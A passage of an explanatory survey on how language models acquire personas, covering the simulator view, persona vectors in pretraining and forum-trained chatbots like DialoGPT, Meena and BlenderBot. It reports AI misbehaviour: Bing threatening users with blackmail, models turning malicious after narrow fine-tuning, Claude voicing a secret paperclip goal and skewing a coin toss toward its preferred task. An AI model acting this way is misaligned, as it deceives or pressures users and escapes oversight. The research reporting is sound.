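A related view is that the model is a simulator and the characters in its output are "simulacra". *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) credits this vocabulary to a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. The distinction is useful because a character can have aims that the network doesn't share. For example, the same network can write both sides of an argument, so it probably doesn't share both speakers' aims.

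Shanahan and colleagues compare a dialogue system to an improvising actor who has not settled on a part. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, and then gives up. The chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates the last response, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well, because it had never chosen one. Each answer had only ruled out some possibilities, much as the careful question in the worked example ruled out most of the hostile users.

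A prompt that describes a friendly assistant leaves many friendly assistants possible, and the conversation narrows them down. The conversation can also lead the model away from friendly characters. Shanahan and colleagues point to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 declared its love for some users and threatened others with blackmail. Such episodes show that a model can learn to play unpleasant characters from its training text. On this view, they don't reveal the model's true self, because there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice" of a base model.

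The 20-questions example is an argument about how sampling works, and the paper has no measurements of how often the object changes. Shanahan and colleagues also take no position on whether a network explicitly represents its characters. Andreas makes the stronger claim that these representations exist and influence the output, and later researchers have tested it on much larger models.

### The persona selection model

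Marks and colleagues brought these ideas together in February 2026 as the persona selection model, though they say the basic idea isn't new. In their account, the characters a model learns in pretraining include real people, fictional people and AI systems, and post-training makes one of them the Assistant. They explain that to predict how a web discussion continues, a model has to simulate its participants, with their goals, writing styles and personalities.

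Much of their evidence comes from training models further on narrow data. Models trained to write insecure code without being asked have gone on to write that they want to harm people. A model trained to use archaic bird names wrote that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. In terms of the formula, the new training makes speakers who would write such things more probable, which also makes their other traits more probable. The broader change doesn't occur when the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, presumably because a decent programmer might comply.

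The insecure-code result is weaker evidence than it looks. Most insecure code probably comes from careless or inexperienced programmers, so if the trained models had become careless instead of malicious, a supporter could have said that the theory predicted this too. A supporter could reply that the vulnerabilities in the training examples look deliberate, which makes malice more likely, but nobody had measured how often malicious people write code like this in the training text. The bird-name result is stronger evidence because few people today would use those names in ordinary writing.

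Other evidence comes from inside the networks. Researchers at OpenAI found a feature, a recurring pattern of activations, that strongly controlled the malicious behaviour of models trained on narrow harmful data. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. More generally, many features found in base models keep roughly the same meaning after post-training. Marks and colleagues warn that this apparent reuse could partly be a streetlight effect, because the reused features may also be the easiest to interpret.

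Marks and colleagues also discuss behaviour that doesn't look much like any person's. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it did but answered that this was incorrect, then corrected itself and apologised. They suspect that the model was trying to portray a knowledgeable character and failing. They may be right, but if every inhuman response counts as a failed portrayal, almost no behaviour could count against the theory.

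Marks and colleagues' main doubt about the theory is whether characters explain everything an AI assistant does. At one extreme, which they call the operating-system view, the network only runs the simulation, and all goals belong to the characters. At the other, the network has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters to achieve something none of them wants, such as keeping the user engaged.

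In one experiment, the user announces a coin toss that will decide between a task Claude likes and one it dislikes, and the model has to write the result as part of the user's message. In one version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time, so its preferences affected text outside the Assistant's own turns. Across many versions of the test, the base model it was trained from gave each result a probability of around 50%, as a good predictor of coin tosses should. This fits well with the picture of a base model as a predictor with many voices and no preferences of its own, so the doubts about completeness apply mainly to post-trained models.

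### Do base models match the range of human replies?

In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) use the mixture formula to argue that base models imitate people better than assistants do. In their version, $z$ covers emotions, beliefs and goals, and an integral replaces the sum. They define a persona mixture model as one whose output matches the distribution of human speakers, and they regard base models as the closest available approximation.

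Their argument starts from the training objective. Lowering the average loss is equivalent to lowering the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from that of the text:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_{u,c} \hat p(u,c)\,\log\frac{\hat p(u \mid c)}{p_\theta(u \mid c)}.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the corpus distribution and $p_\theta$ is the model's. The divergence is zero when the model gives every reply a probability equal to its frequency in the corpus. Kang and colleagues add the conditions that training gets close to this ideal and that the corpus represents how people write. The second condition is doubtful for forum text, because after filtering like Dolma's, the model learns only the distribution of the people and posts that remain.

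To test the argument, the researchers compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They used human conversations from Reddit, chats between people and AI systems, and conversations about practical tasks. For Reddit, they sampled 1,024 conversations and had each model write eight possible next turns.

One of the study's measures compared how well a model predicted human replies with how well it predicted its own. A model that has learned the human distribution should predict both about equally well. This was nearly true of the base models, but the instruction-tuned models predicted their own replies very well and human replies much less well. They wrote in a narrower voice, even when instructed to write as the user.

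The result supports the idea that base models keep a wide range of voices. It reveals less about how they do it, because a network could match human replies on average without representing speakers. The comparison also uses models that were already trained, so it doesn't show which part of the corpus the range came from.

Kang and colleagues also explain why a brief character description often produces inconsistent people. "A 60-year-old woman from Ohio" fits both a retired nurse who loves opera and a truck driver who hates it, so two runs from that description may produce one of each. This isn't an error, just as it isn't an error for a model playing 20 questions to name a different object on each run. To keep a model to one person, they give it a sample of that person's conversation, which narrows $p(z \mid c)$ far more than a list of traits does.

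Base models still drift off topic and can lose track of a speaker's intentions in long conversations. Kang and colleagues got the best overall accuracy and diversity by having a base model write several candidate replies and an instruction-tuned model pick one without changing it.

### When personas appear during pretraining

If speakers come from pretraining, there should be signs of them before post-training begins. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in checkpoints, or saved copies, of two open models. They used 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion training tokens, and 15 of Apertus, a multilingual 8-billion-parameter model, from 210 billion to 15 trillion tokens. The four personas they chose were evil, sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear),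 impolite and humorous.

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. To find one, the researchers wrote pairs of descriptions of a character called Alex. In the evil pair, one Alex enjoys causing pain and the other is devoted to people's wellbeing. After each description came the start of a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's wallet full of cash, and the model continued the text. GPT-4.1-mini scored the continuations from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept those that scored above 50 on both. They then subtracted the average activations for the opposite character, $\bar h^-$, from those for the character with the trait, $\bar h^+$:

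$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}.$$

To see whether the direction affected behaviour, they added it to the activations while the model responded to 20 new, neutral prompts:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the typical size of the model's activations and $c$ is the strength of the push. If the character in the output becomes more evil, the direction helps to produce evil text and doesn't just accompany it.

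#### Early appearance and later change

In Olmo 3, usable persona directions appeared at about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining. Earlier checkpoints wrote text that was too incoherent or failed to express the personas. The directions may have existed undetected before then, because the method only works on models that can write a recognisable Alex. In Apertus, the researchers found persona directions in the earliest available checkpoint, at 1.4% of pretraining, so it is unknown when they first appeared.

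The personas developed at different rates. The evil direction reached close to its full effect almost at once, while humour was still weak in Olmo 3 at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that evil is simple and common online and that humour takes more skill with language. This is plausible, but they did not count examples of either in the training text. Humour was easier to induce in Apertus, which had a different data mixture and training recipe.

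The directions kept changing after they appeared. The earliest ones in Olmo 3 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 means the same direction, 0 means no relation), but they still worked. As controls, the researchers tried random directions and directions computed after shuffling the labels on the continuations. These had almost no effect, while the real directions had effects three to ten times as large.

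#### Descriptions, dialogue and stories

For the evil persona, the researchers also varied the prompt format. Besides character descriptions, they used short dialogues in which Alex speaks next and stories about a person with bad intentions. The table shows how many points each direction added to Olmo 3's evil score, which was below 2 without any of them.

| Format used to find the direction | Added on descriptions | Added on dialogues | Added on stories |
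|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogue | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 (not significant) |
| Story | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

A direction found in stories made characters in dialogues more evil, and directions found in dialogues affected descriptions. The directions were fairly different, with cosine similarities below 0.5. In the table, the story direction had the largest effect on dialogues, but the dialogue direction had the largest effect when the researchers used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge. These results are not enough to conclude that a model's villains in conversation come from stories. The evidence that traits carry over between formats is much stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the formats.

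#### Effects after post-training

Many of the early directions also worked in the finished assistants. Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied them to Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect of the impolite direction. The evil and sycophantic directions weakened when preference training began, and reinforcement learning changed little more. The researchers conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly it shows.

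In Apertus, however, directions for evil from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained version, although early directions for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still worked. Both models had usable representations of such traits long before anyone trained them to be assistants. How well an early direction works on the post-trained model seems to depend on the trait and the training recipe.

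The study doesn't establish which data forms the directions. Olmo 3's Reddit flashcards can't have created them, because the directions were already present at 13 billion tokens and the flashcards were added only in midtraining. Forum pages in the earlier web text might have contributed, as might novels, news reports, film summaries and any other text in which people behave badly.

### What would count against the theory

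The mixture formula can't be wrong. It follows from the rules of probability for any way of sorting speakers, including by shoe size. The claim that could be wrong is that networks learn something like it, with internal representations of speakers that influence their replies. Several possible findings would count against that claim:

- Changing clues about the speaker, while keeping the topic the same, makes no difference to a base model's replies.
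- Researchers can read a speaker's traits from the activations, but altering those activations doesn't change the text.
- Directions for traits appear only after post-training.
- Models trained on very different mixtures of speakers have the same range of voices.

The theory has done well on the first three tests, at least for the traits and models that researchers have tried. Prompting with Professor Smith improved truthfulness, changing activations altered reviews and characters, and the persona directions appeared early in pretraining. A less ambitious explanation is still possible, because a direction that produces evil text might represent violent subject matter as well as a violent character, and the judges scored the result without separating the two. In a more demanding test, researchers would request the same recipe or bug fix from different speakers and check whether the direction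 changed only their manner.

The last item is the most relevant to forums, and it requires experiments on the training data. Evidence from finished models can't replace these experiments, because training has already mixed all the sources together.

### Why the speakers need not come from forums

Suppose a corpus has several sources, and source $s$ has mixture weight $w_s$. The overall prior for a type of speaker is

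$$p(z) = \sum_s w_s\, p(z \mid s).$$

If forums make up 5% of the training text and fiction 15%, and hostile speakers account for 30% of the forum text and 10% of the fiction, each source contributes 0.015 to the prior probability of a hostile speaker. The hostility of a model's reply then doesn't by itself indicate which source was responsible.

The prompt can change which source of a hostile line is more likely. If usernames and posting times are 100 times as common before a hostile forum reply as before a hostile line in a novel, a prompt that contains them multiplies the odds of the forum source over the fictional one by 100. This is the best theoretical argument for the influence of forums. It applies most clearly to prompts that look like threads, and much less to a question without forum markers or to a user-assistant dialogue.

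But the argument depends on the model keeping what it learns from different sources separate, and the experiments with evil characters suggest that it partly combines them. If a direction found in stories can make a speaker in a dialogue more malicious, then novels may affect how a model plays a rude forum user, and vice versa for forum threads and fictional villains. The forum layout might determine a speaker's vocabulary and length of reply, while the speaker's character comes as much from fiction as from forums.

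Novelists also often name a character's motives and then show the resulting behaviour, which helps a model connect the word "malice" with malicious acts. Most threads contain the behaviour without the explanation, though other users may supply one, usually an unkind one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found their main directions with explicit character descriptions, and even their dialogues looked more like short scripts than forum threads. Some of the resulting text resembles a thriller. When they added the evil direction to an early Olmo 3 checkpoint and asked how Alex would deal with business competitors, the model described him killing and maiming them. This may reflect the prompts more than the corpus, but it is little evidence that the model learned the persona from forums.

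Shanahan and colleagues list novels, screenplays, biographies, interviews and newspaper articles as sources of a model's characters, and leave out forums. Marks and colleagues include forums, but one of their most striking examples probably comes from stories about AI takeover. When they gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about its secret goal, it continued with making paperclips, a standard example in those stories. They think it very unlikely that post-training taught this. The source is still uncertain, because people have also discussed the paperclip story at great length on forums.

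## What models trained mainly on Reddit conversations were like

Between 2019 and 2022, Microsoft, Google and Facebook trained several dialogue models on forum and social media conversations. Current assistants are far better at nearly everything these models did, but the older models are still the clearest case of forum text setting a model's voice, because their training data had few other sources of conversational style.

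### From comment trees to replies

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained DialoGPT, the first of these systems, on 147 million exchanges posted on Reddit between 2005 and 2017. They extracted every path from the top of a comment tree to the bottom. They skipped subreddits known for offensive content and removed replies that contained phrases from a blocklist. They also removed bland replies, about 1% of the data, which they defined as those made up almost entirely of very common three-word sequences.

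Some DialoGPT models started from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and others were trained from scratch. The larger models did about equally well either way on automatic measures of overlap with human replies. The 1.8 billion words of Reddit text were therefore enough on their own to produce Reddit-like replies, at least by those measures.

Google's Meena followed two months later. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) describes its training data as "public domain social media conversations" arranged in message trees, which fits Reddit but also other sites. Meena was trained to predict each message in a path through a tree, using up to seven earlier messages as context. If a filter removed a message, all the replies below it were removed too. Training made 164 passes over the resulting 40 billion words.

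Facebook's BlenderBot also learned from Reddit, while Google's LaMDA took only half of its training data from forums.

| Model | Conversational training text | Largest version | Later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 147 million Reddit exchanges | 762 million parameters | None |
| Meena | 867 million pairs of context and reply | 2.6 billion | None |
| BlenderBot | 1.5 billion Reddit comments | 9.4 billion | Conversations between crowdworkers |
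| LaMDA | 1.12 billion forum dialogues, plus web text | 137 billion | Crowdworkers' ratings and corrections |

### What the human evaluations counted

Each team measured something different, so their scores don't form a single ranking.

Zhang and colleagues tested DialoGPT by showing judges two replies to the same Reddit conversation and asking which was more relevant, more informative and more likely to be human. When one reply came from a person and the other from the 345-million-parameter model, judges picked the person's as more human-like 50% of the time and the model's 45% of the time, and were undecided in the rest. The paper's appendix describes the differences as statistically insignificant, but its table gives a p-value of 0.0001 for human-likeness, and only the difference in relevance was not significant.

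Another version of DialoGPT beat the real replies, 50% to 46%, but many of the real replies were erratic or relied on memes the judges didn't know, which made them easier to beat. One judge complained that "I was today years old when I realized this" did not seem human. A reply close to the average of what Redditors might write could look more human than one a particular Redditor wrote.

Adiwardana and colleagues wanted a measure that would penalise safe, empty replies. Crowdworkers first decided whether a reply made sense in context, which ruled out anything confusing, illogical or factually wrong. If it did, they decided whether it was specific to that context. After "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" is sensible but unspecific, while a reply about Roger Federer is both. The final score is the average of the two percentages:

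$$\text{SSA} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{sensibleness} + \text{specificity}).$$

"Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot" shows why specificity matters with a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers rated 70% of its replies as sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT. None of its replies were specific, so its sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) was 35%, against 51% for DialoGPT.

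In free conversations of at least 14 turns, the full version of Meena scored 79%. People scored 86%, with 97% of their turns sensible but only 75% specific. DialoGPT scored 48%. However, Microsoft had not released software for choosing DialoGPT's words, so the Google team wrote its own. Humour and empathy did not count towards the score.

The same study linked these scores to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts real text:

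$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right).$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Across versions of Meena, differences in perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA. Versions that were better at predicting what people on social media would write next were also more sensible and specific in conversation. This is good evidence that the skill came from learning the training text. But all the versions learned from the same text, so the result doesn't show that forums are better training data for conversation than other sources.

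For LaMDA, Google added a third question, whether a reply was interesting, and separate ratings for safety and factual support. Crowdworkers rated 92.3% of the fine-tuned model's replies as sensible. According to the *LaMDA* paper, a model might have to be several orders of magnitude larger to reach this figure through pretraining alone.

### Why BlenderBot's developers added curated conversations

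BlenderBot's developers gave two reasons for not stopping at Reddit. Threads are group discussions, while a chatbot usually talks with one person, and the data remained noisy even after filtering. They therefore fine-tuned the models on four sets of conversations between crowdworkers:

- In ConvAI2, two strangers get to know each other, each playing a character from a short description.
- In Empathetic Dialogues, one person describes an emotional situation and the other listens.
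- In Wizard of Wikipedia, people discuss a topic in depth with help from Wikipedia.
- Blended Skill Talk combines the other three.

Together these contain about 460,000 utterances, or one for every 3,300 Reddit comments in the earlier training.

The team showed judges two whole conversations and asked which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long time. The fine-tuned 2.7-billion-parameter model beat Meena 75% to 25%. The version trained only on Reddit did about as well as Meena, at 53% to 47%. A second set of comparisons, against conversations between people, separates the effect of the training data from the effect of decoding, the method for choosing words from the model's probabilities.

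| System | How often judges preferred it to a human |
|---|---|
| Meena | 28% |
| BlenderBot 2.7B, Reddit only | 36% |
| BlenderBot 2.7B, fine-tuned, no minimum reply length | 21% |
| BlenderBot 2.7B, fine-tuned, minimum of 20 tokens per reply | 49% |

The last two rows show the same model with and without a rule that forced it to write longer replies. The rule more than doubled its score, and without it the model did worse than the Reddit-only version. Fine-tuning helped, but a poor choice of decoding could hide the benefit completely.

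The 49% also overstates the model's ability. The conversations were short and began with "Hi!", so they mostly covered shallow topics, and *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* warns that the problem was much further from solved than this score suggests.

Fine-tuning on a very small amount of curated dialogue improved the persona in some ways, but it also replaced some of Reddit's style with that of crowdworkers paid to get acquainted. In 100 conversations, the model used the phrase "have any hobbies" 34 times, while people never used it in the same number of utterances. The developers also suspected that ConvAI2 had made the model too quick to change the subject.

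### Invented lives

Models trained on forum conversations regularly wrote as if they were people with homes, jobs and memories. Adiwardana and colleagues asked a version of Meena why it liked the ocean and printed ten sampled answers. In one, the speaker had moved to Hawaii a year earlier and was going to college for marine biology. In three others, the speaker came from the Pacific Northwest, was born in the desert, or lived in California and went to the beach almost every weekend.

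Forum text is a good explanation for this, because people on forums often support an opinion with something from their own lives, and a question about liking the ocean invites that. Each sampled answer imitates a different person. A model trained on an encyclopedia would have far fewer such people to imitate.

But whether the biographies appeared depended on the decoding method. The researchers put the same question to the same model using beam search, which keeps the most probable partial replies at each step and looks for the most probable whole reply. All ten results were variations on "I don't like the ocean, I love it" or "Why don't you like the ocean?", and none mentioned a home town. The biographies were in the model's distribution either way, but any single biography is improbable, so a search for the most probable reply returns none of them.

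In a longer conversation, the invented lives soon became hard to believe. One user told Meena that a joke was lame and asked where the model had heard it. Meena answered that it had heard the joke in the food court at the mall. The user replied, "wow, i didn't know you could walk!"

BlenderBot is a less clear case because its invented life can't come from Reddit alone. Its developers gave it a two-sentence character before each evaluation, such as a video game designer, and had fine-tuned it on data that trained it to talk like the character it was given. It also tended to copy the user's life. If the user had a dog, it would often say it had one too and loved walking it. The developers saw the same copying in conversations with Meena, which had no such fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning data can't be the only cause.

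Google didn't try to remove this trait from LaMDA entirely. When crowdworkers checked its claims against outside sources, they left out statements about the life of an "improvised persona", such as having baked three cakes last week. LaMDA's factual support score of 73.2% therefore covers claims about real people but not invented personal experiences. An early draft of one LaMDA reply stated that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, although he was active decades before her first solo exhibitions.

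### Bland replies, repetition and contradictions

Blandness seems to come mostly from decoding. A reply such as "I don't know" fits thousands of conversations, so it can be more probable than any particular interesting reply even if most people would write something interesting. DialoGPT's developers had already removed the blandest replies from the training data, but still found it useful to correct for blandness afterwards. They generated 16 candidate replies and used a second model to estimate how well each one predicted the message before it:

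$$\hat u = \arg\max_{u} \; p(c \mid u).$$

Here $c$ is the conversation so far and $u$ is a candidate reply. "I don't know" could follow almost anything, so it gives little help in guessing $c$ and scores badly. Judges found replies chosen this way more informative than ordinary DialoGPT replies, 54% to 41%. When the team tried to train the model directly for this goal, it learned to repeat the user's message, which makes that message easy to guess but is useless as a reply.

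Repetition across turns was also common, appearing towards the end of about a third of conversations with the basic version of Meena. In one, the model told a joke about a scarecrow who was outstanding in his field, then gave the same punchline to questions about a chicken and a mouse. A simple rule that discarded replies too similar to earlier turns hid most of this repetition without changing the model or its training data, and raised Meena's SSA from 74% to 79%.

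Contradictions are harder to explain. In another conversation, Meena recommended Paris as a beautiful city and later said it would love to go there, and the user asked whether it was lying. The structure of forum threads may contribute. A path through the reply tree can place a comment from someone who has been to Paris directly before one from someone who hasn't. A model that treats each message as the next turn is therefore trained on many conversations in which personal details conflict because they come from different people.

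Better models contradicted themselves less. Replies such as "I like pizza, but I don't like it" appeared often in versions of Meena with higher perplexity and much less in the best version, which was trained on the same data. BlenderBot's developers also saw fewer contradictions in their larger models. Forum threads may make it harder to learn a consistent speaker, but much of the inconsistency came from models that hadn't learned their data well enough. Nobody in these studies trained the same model on threads with and without speaker names, which would test the effect of the format directly.

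### Offensive replies

For offensive replies, the evidence points much more strongly to the training text. BlenderBot's developers had their smallest model, with 90 million parameters, reply to Reddit threads and to the friendly ConvAI2 conversations. A classifier then flagged unsafe replies.

| Replies by | Flagged after Reddit threads | Flagged after ConvAI2 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| People in the original data | 18.5% | 3.8% |
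| Model trained on Reddit only | 17.8% | 12.1% |
| Same model after fine-tuning | 9.5% | 1.6% |

When replying to Reddit threads, the Reddit-only model was about as offensive as the people it had learned from. In friendly conversations, it was more than three times as offensive as the human speakers, so the prompt only partly moved it away from the tone of Reddit. Part of that gap arose because the human speakers were crowdworkers with instructions not to use toxic language. The fine-tuned model still produced many more unsafe replies to Reddit threads than to friendly conversations, so the surrounding text mattered a lot even after the training had changed.

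The same models rarely used words from a list of banned terms. In the friendly conversations, only 0.10% of the Reddit-only model's replies contained one, compared with 0.32% of the human replies. Most of the flagged replies must therefore have been offensive without using a listed term, or the classifier was wrong to flag them. Such errors are plausible. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) examined a different, widely used classifier, which defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to drive people out of a discussion. That classifier's scores correlated with the researchers' own judgements at 0.83 for web documents, but only 0.65 for text written by GPT-2.

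Google compared pretrained LaMDA models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters and found that quality improved with size but safety hardly changed. The developers expected this, since a model that better predicts a corpus of safe and unsafe replies should reproduce both. A better fit to the same data did reduce contradictions, however. Fine-tuning on crowdworkers' safety ratings improved safety.

Google also used the ratings to find examples of the behaviour it wanted in the forum data, which had also supplied the behaviour it wanted to remove. LaMDA learned to score replies for safety and quality, and Google applied these scores to 2.5 million turns of dialogue from pretraining. About 800,000 turns passed, and Google trained the model further on those.

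The other developers relied more on filters. Meena had a classifier that blocked potentially toxic replies before users saw them, and Microsoft held back DialoGPT's code for generating text because the model sometimes produced toxic output.

### OPT-175B and the move to general models

Zhang and colleagues at Meta, a separate team from DialoGPT's, released the OPT models in 2022. These were general language models, and Reddit was only one part of their training data. The team built them with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters to match the size and performance of GPT-3. They tested dialogue as one of many abilities, alongside standard language tasks, and examined the models for bias, toxicity and hate speech.

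Reddit is the obvious explanation when DialoGPT writes like a Redditor, but a chatty reply from OPT could have several sources. Good scores on dialogue tests are also harder to interpret for OPT, because its broad training corpus might contain the test conversations or close copies of them. Researchers have to check for that overlap before they can attribute the scores to conversational skill.

### Can readers still spot an imitation of Reddit?

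General models can now imitate whole Reddit threads well enough to fool many readers. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) took real discussions from December 2023 on subjects such as food, sport and relationships, and had GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B rewrite them with new text. They kept each thread's reply structure and the approximate length of every comment. A separate instance of the model wrote each comment, given the post and the comments generated so far. Participants saw the real and generated threads side by side, with the same usernames and profile pictures, and tried to pick the human one.

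The analysis covered 1,205 choices by 203 people. They mistook the generated thread for the real one 39% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. The rate was 34% for GPT-4o and 44% for Llama 3. Longer threads were not reliably easier to identify, although people did best on threads with eight comments. The researchers compare the 39% with a traditional pass mark of 30% for the Turing test, but that threshold has little meaning here because participants knew exactly one of the two threads was fake.

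Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 did better partly because Meta probably trained it on social media conversations. This is possible, but the two models also differ in size, post-training and other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that data.

The prompt that produced this result described the model as a Reddit user who wanted to express opinions and did not use Reddit "to help others or as an assistant". It also told the model not to state agreement with others or reassure them, to include some typos, and often to leave off the final full stop. The researchers revised the prompt once after a pilot study but don't explain these lines. The model probably needed them because post-training had made helpfulness its default, whereas DialoGPT had never learned to be an assistant and needed no such instructions.

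Even when prompted to act like Redditors, the models kept traces of the assistant. Among the 58 participants who identified at least 80% of the threads correctly, most mentioned style, including writing that was too formal or polite. Some noticed too much agreement or explanation. About 12% mentioned a lack of authenticity, such as missing personal stories and opinions. Meena had adopted the persona of a marine biology student in Hawaii after a single question about the ocean, but these much more capable models often left out the personal details that make a Reddit comment convincing.

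The researchers generated the threads in December 2024, so the 39% figure is a poor guide to what 2026 models can do. They also didn't give the models individual characters to play or example comments to copy, and either might have made the threads harder to spot.

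## Argument, hostility and agreement in base-model replies

In tests on Reddit threads, models were often rude but still agreed with the previous comment more often than they disagreed with it. Whether a base model trained on forums seems quarrelsome therefore depends on which of three traits a test measures. Hostile language insults or demeans someone, disagreement rejects what the other speaker said, and agreement accepts it. The table gives invented replies to the comment "Cyclists are idiots and deserve to get hit."

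| Reply | Language | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| "Ha, and then they whine about it." | Hostile | Agrees |
| "I know, right? They make me so nervous." | Polite | Agrees |
| "Most of the ones I see stop at the lights." | Polite | Disagrees |
| "Says the idiot who never checks his mirrors." | Hostile | Disagrees |

A classifier that looks for rude words would probably not flag "I know, right?", although the reply endorses a wish to see people hurt. Counting only disagreements would group the calm remark about traffic lights with the insult about mirrors.

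### What Reddit users agree with

Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured offensiveness and stance separately in *Just Say No*. They collected 2,000 Reddit threads from May to October 2019, half from any subreddit and half from subreddits known for offensive content. Offensive comments are rare in a random sample, so they chose half of the threads from those whose last comment a classifier had flagged as offensive. The 345-million-parameter DialoGPT and the largest GPT-3 model each wrote a reply to every thread. GPT-3's prompt introduced the text as a conversation between several people on Reddit.

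Five crowdworkers read each thread. They marked each comment as offensive if it was toxic, rude or disrespectful towards a person or group, whether or not the writer meant it that way. They also marked whether it agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards each earlier comment. A sarcastic "really?" could count as disagreement. The researchers accepted an "offensive" or "agree" label if at least two workers chose it.

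Of the human replies to offensive comments, 41.62% agreed with the comment, compared with 12.89% of replies to inoffensive comments. Stance was hard to judge, and the workers labeling it had a consistency of only 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, their combined labels closely matched those of a careful in-house annotator on 40 threads. In an automated count over five million threads, users also agreed with offensive comments about three times as often as with inoffensive ones, though the classifier used for the count often misjudged agreement.

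Most pairs of comments in the labelled threads were neutral, and agreement was about four times as common as disagreement. Baheti and colleagues suspect that people avoid replying to offensive comments unless they share the view.

An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 people read an offensive comment, and 20 of them like it. If half of those 20 reply, but only one in ten of the other 80 do, the thread gains ten replies in favour and eight against. Then 56% of the replies agree with the comment, although 80% of the readers object to it. A model trained on the thread learns only from the replies, so its training data leaves out the 72 readers who objected but didn't reply.

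### Rude and agreeable at once

DialoGPT and GPT-3 were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one, a weaker form of the human pattern. Crowdworkers marked 389 of GPT-3's 2,000 replies as offensive and 179 of DialoGPT's. Human replies were offensive more often than either model's.

A model that copies this pattern can seem both agreeable and toxic because agreeing with an insult often means insulting its target again. In the labelled threads, 90.7% of the human replies that agreed with an offensive comment were themselves offensive. An insult in the prompt also makes a hostile next speaker more likely, as in the earlier worked example of inferring a speaker. The agreement and toxicity scores both rise because the model continues the thread as its usual participants would.

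DialoGPT still made personal attacks, even though its developers had excluded threads with phrases on a blocklist from its training data. Only 3.35% of its offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 39.59% of GPT-3's and 66.47% of those by Reddit users.

In a further test, two annotators judged replies to 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment. The test also included BlenderBot, which had been trained on Reddit and then on polite conversations between crowdworkers, and a version of DialoGPT that the researchers had trained further on Reddit replies that were inoffensive and neutral in stance.

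| Model | Agreed | Disagreed | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 21.2% | 7.2% | 26.0% |
| BlenderBot | 26.0% | 14.4% | 13.6% |
| DialoGPT with further training on inoffensive, neutral replies | 17.2% | 8.4% | 18.4% |

BlenderBot was the least offensive model, but it both agreed and disagreed more than the others. It often began with phrases such as "I know right?", which suit a friendly chat and are a problem only when the other person has just insulted someone. Its politeness training reduced hostility but didn't teach it when to withhold agreement. DialoGPT's low rates of agreement and disagreement may partly reflect confusion, since a reply that makes no sense is unlikely to express a clear position, and the annotators found only 65% of its replies plausible.

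For DialoGPT, Reddit is the obvious source of the pattern. GPT-3 is a less certain case because its developers added no separate forum archive, and it was prompted to continue a Reddit thread. The result is good evidence that a general base model can write like an unpleasant Reddit user when prompted for a Reddit conversation. It doesn't show how GPT-3 would reply to an ordinary question. GPT-3's replies were also more than twice as long as DialoGPT's on average, so each one had more text that could be offensive.

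### Toxic text from harmless prompts

Base models can also produce toxic text when the prompt is inoffensive. *RealToxicityPrompts* split sentences from web pages in half and had models write 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each opening. It measured how often an automated classifier rated at least one of the 25 as toxic.

| Model | Training text | At least one toxic continuation, harmless prompts | The same, toxic prompts |
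|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | Books | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | Pages linked from Reddit | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | Common Crawl, linked pages, books and Wikipedia | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL, with a marker for web text | Mixed, with a marker for each type of text | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL, with a marker for Wikipedia | The same model | 44% | 82% |

A rate of 50% over 25 attempts is less alarming than it sounds. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk $p$ on each attempt, then

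$$1 - (1-p)^{25} = 0.5,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.027$, or about one toxic continuation in 37. The true average would be somewhat higher because some prompts are riskier than others. For a public chatbot, even this rate would be a serious problem.

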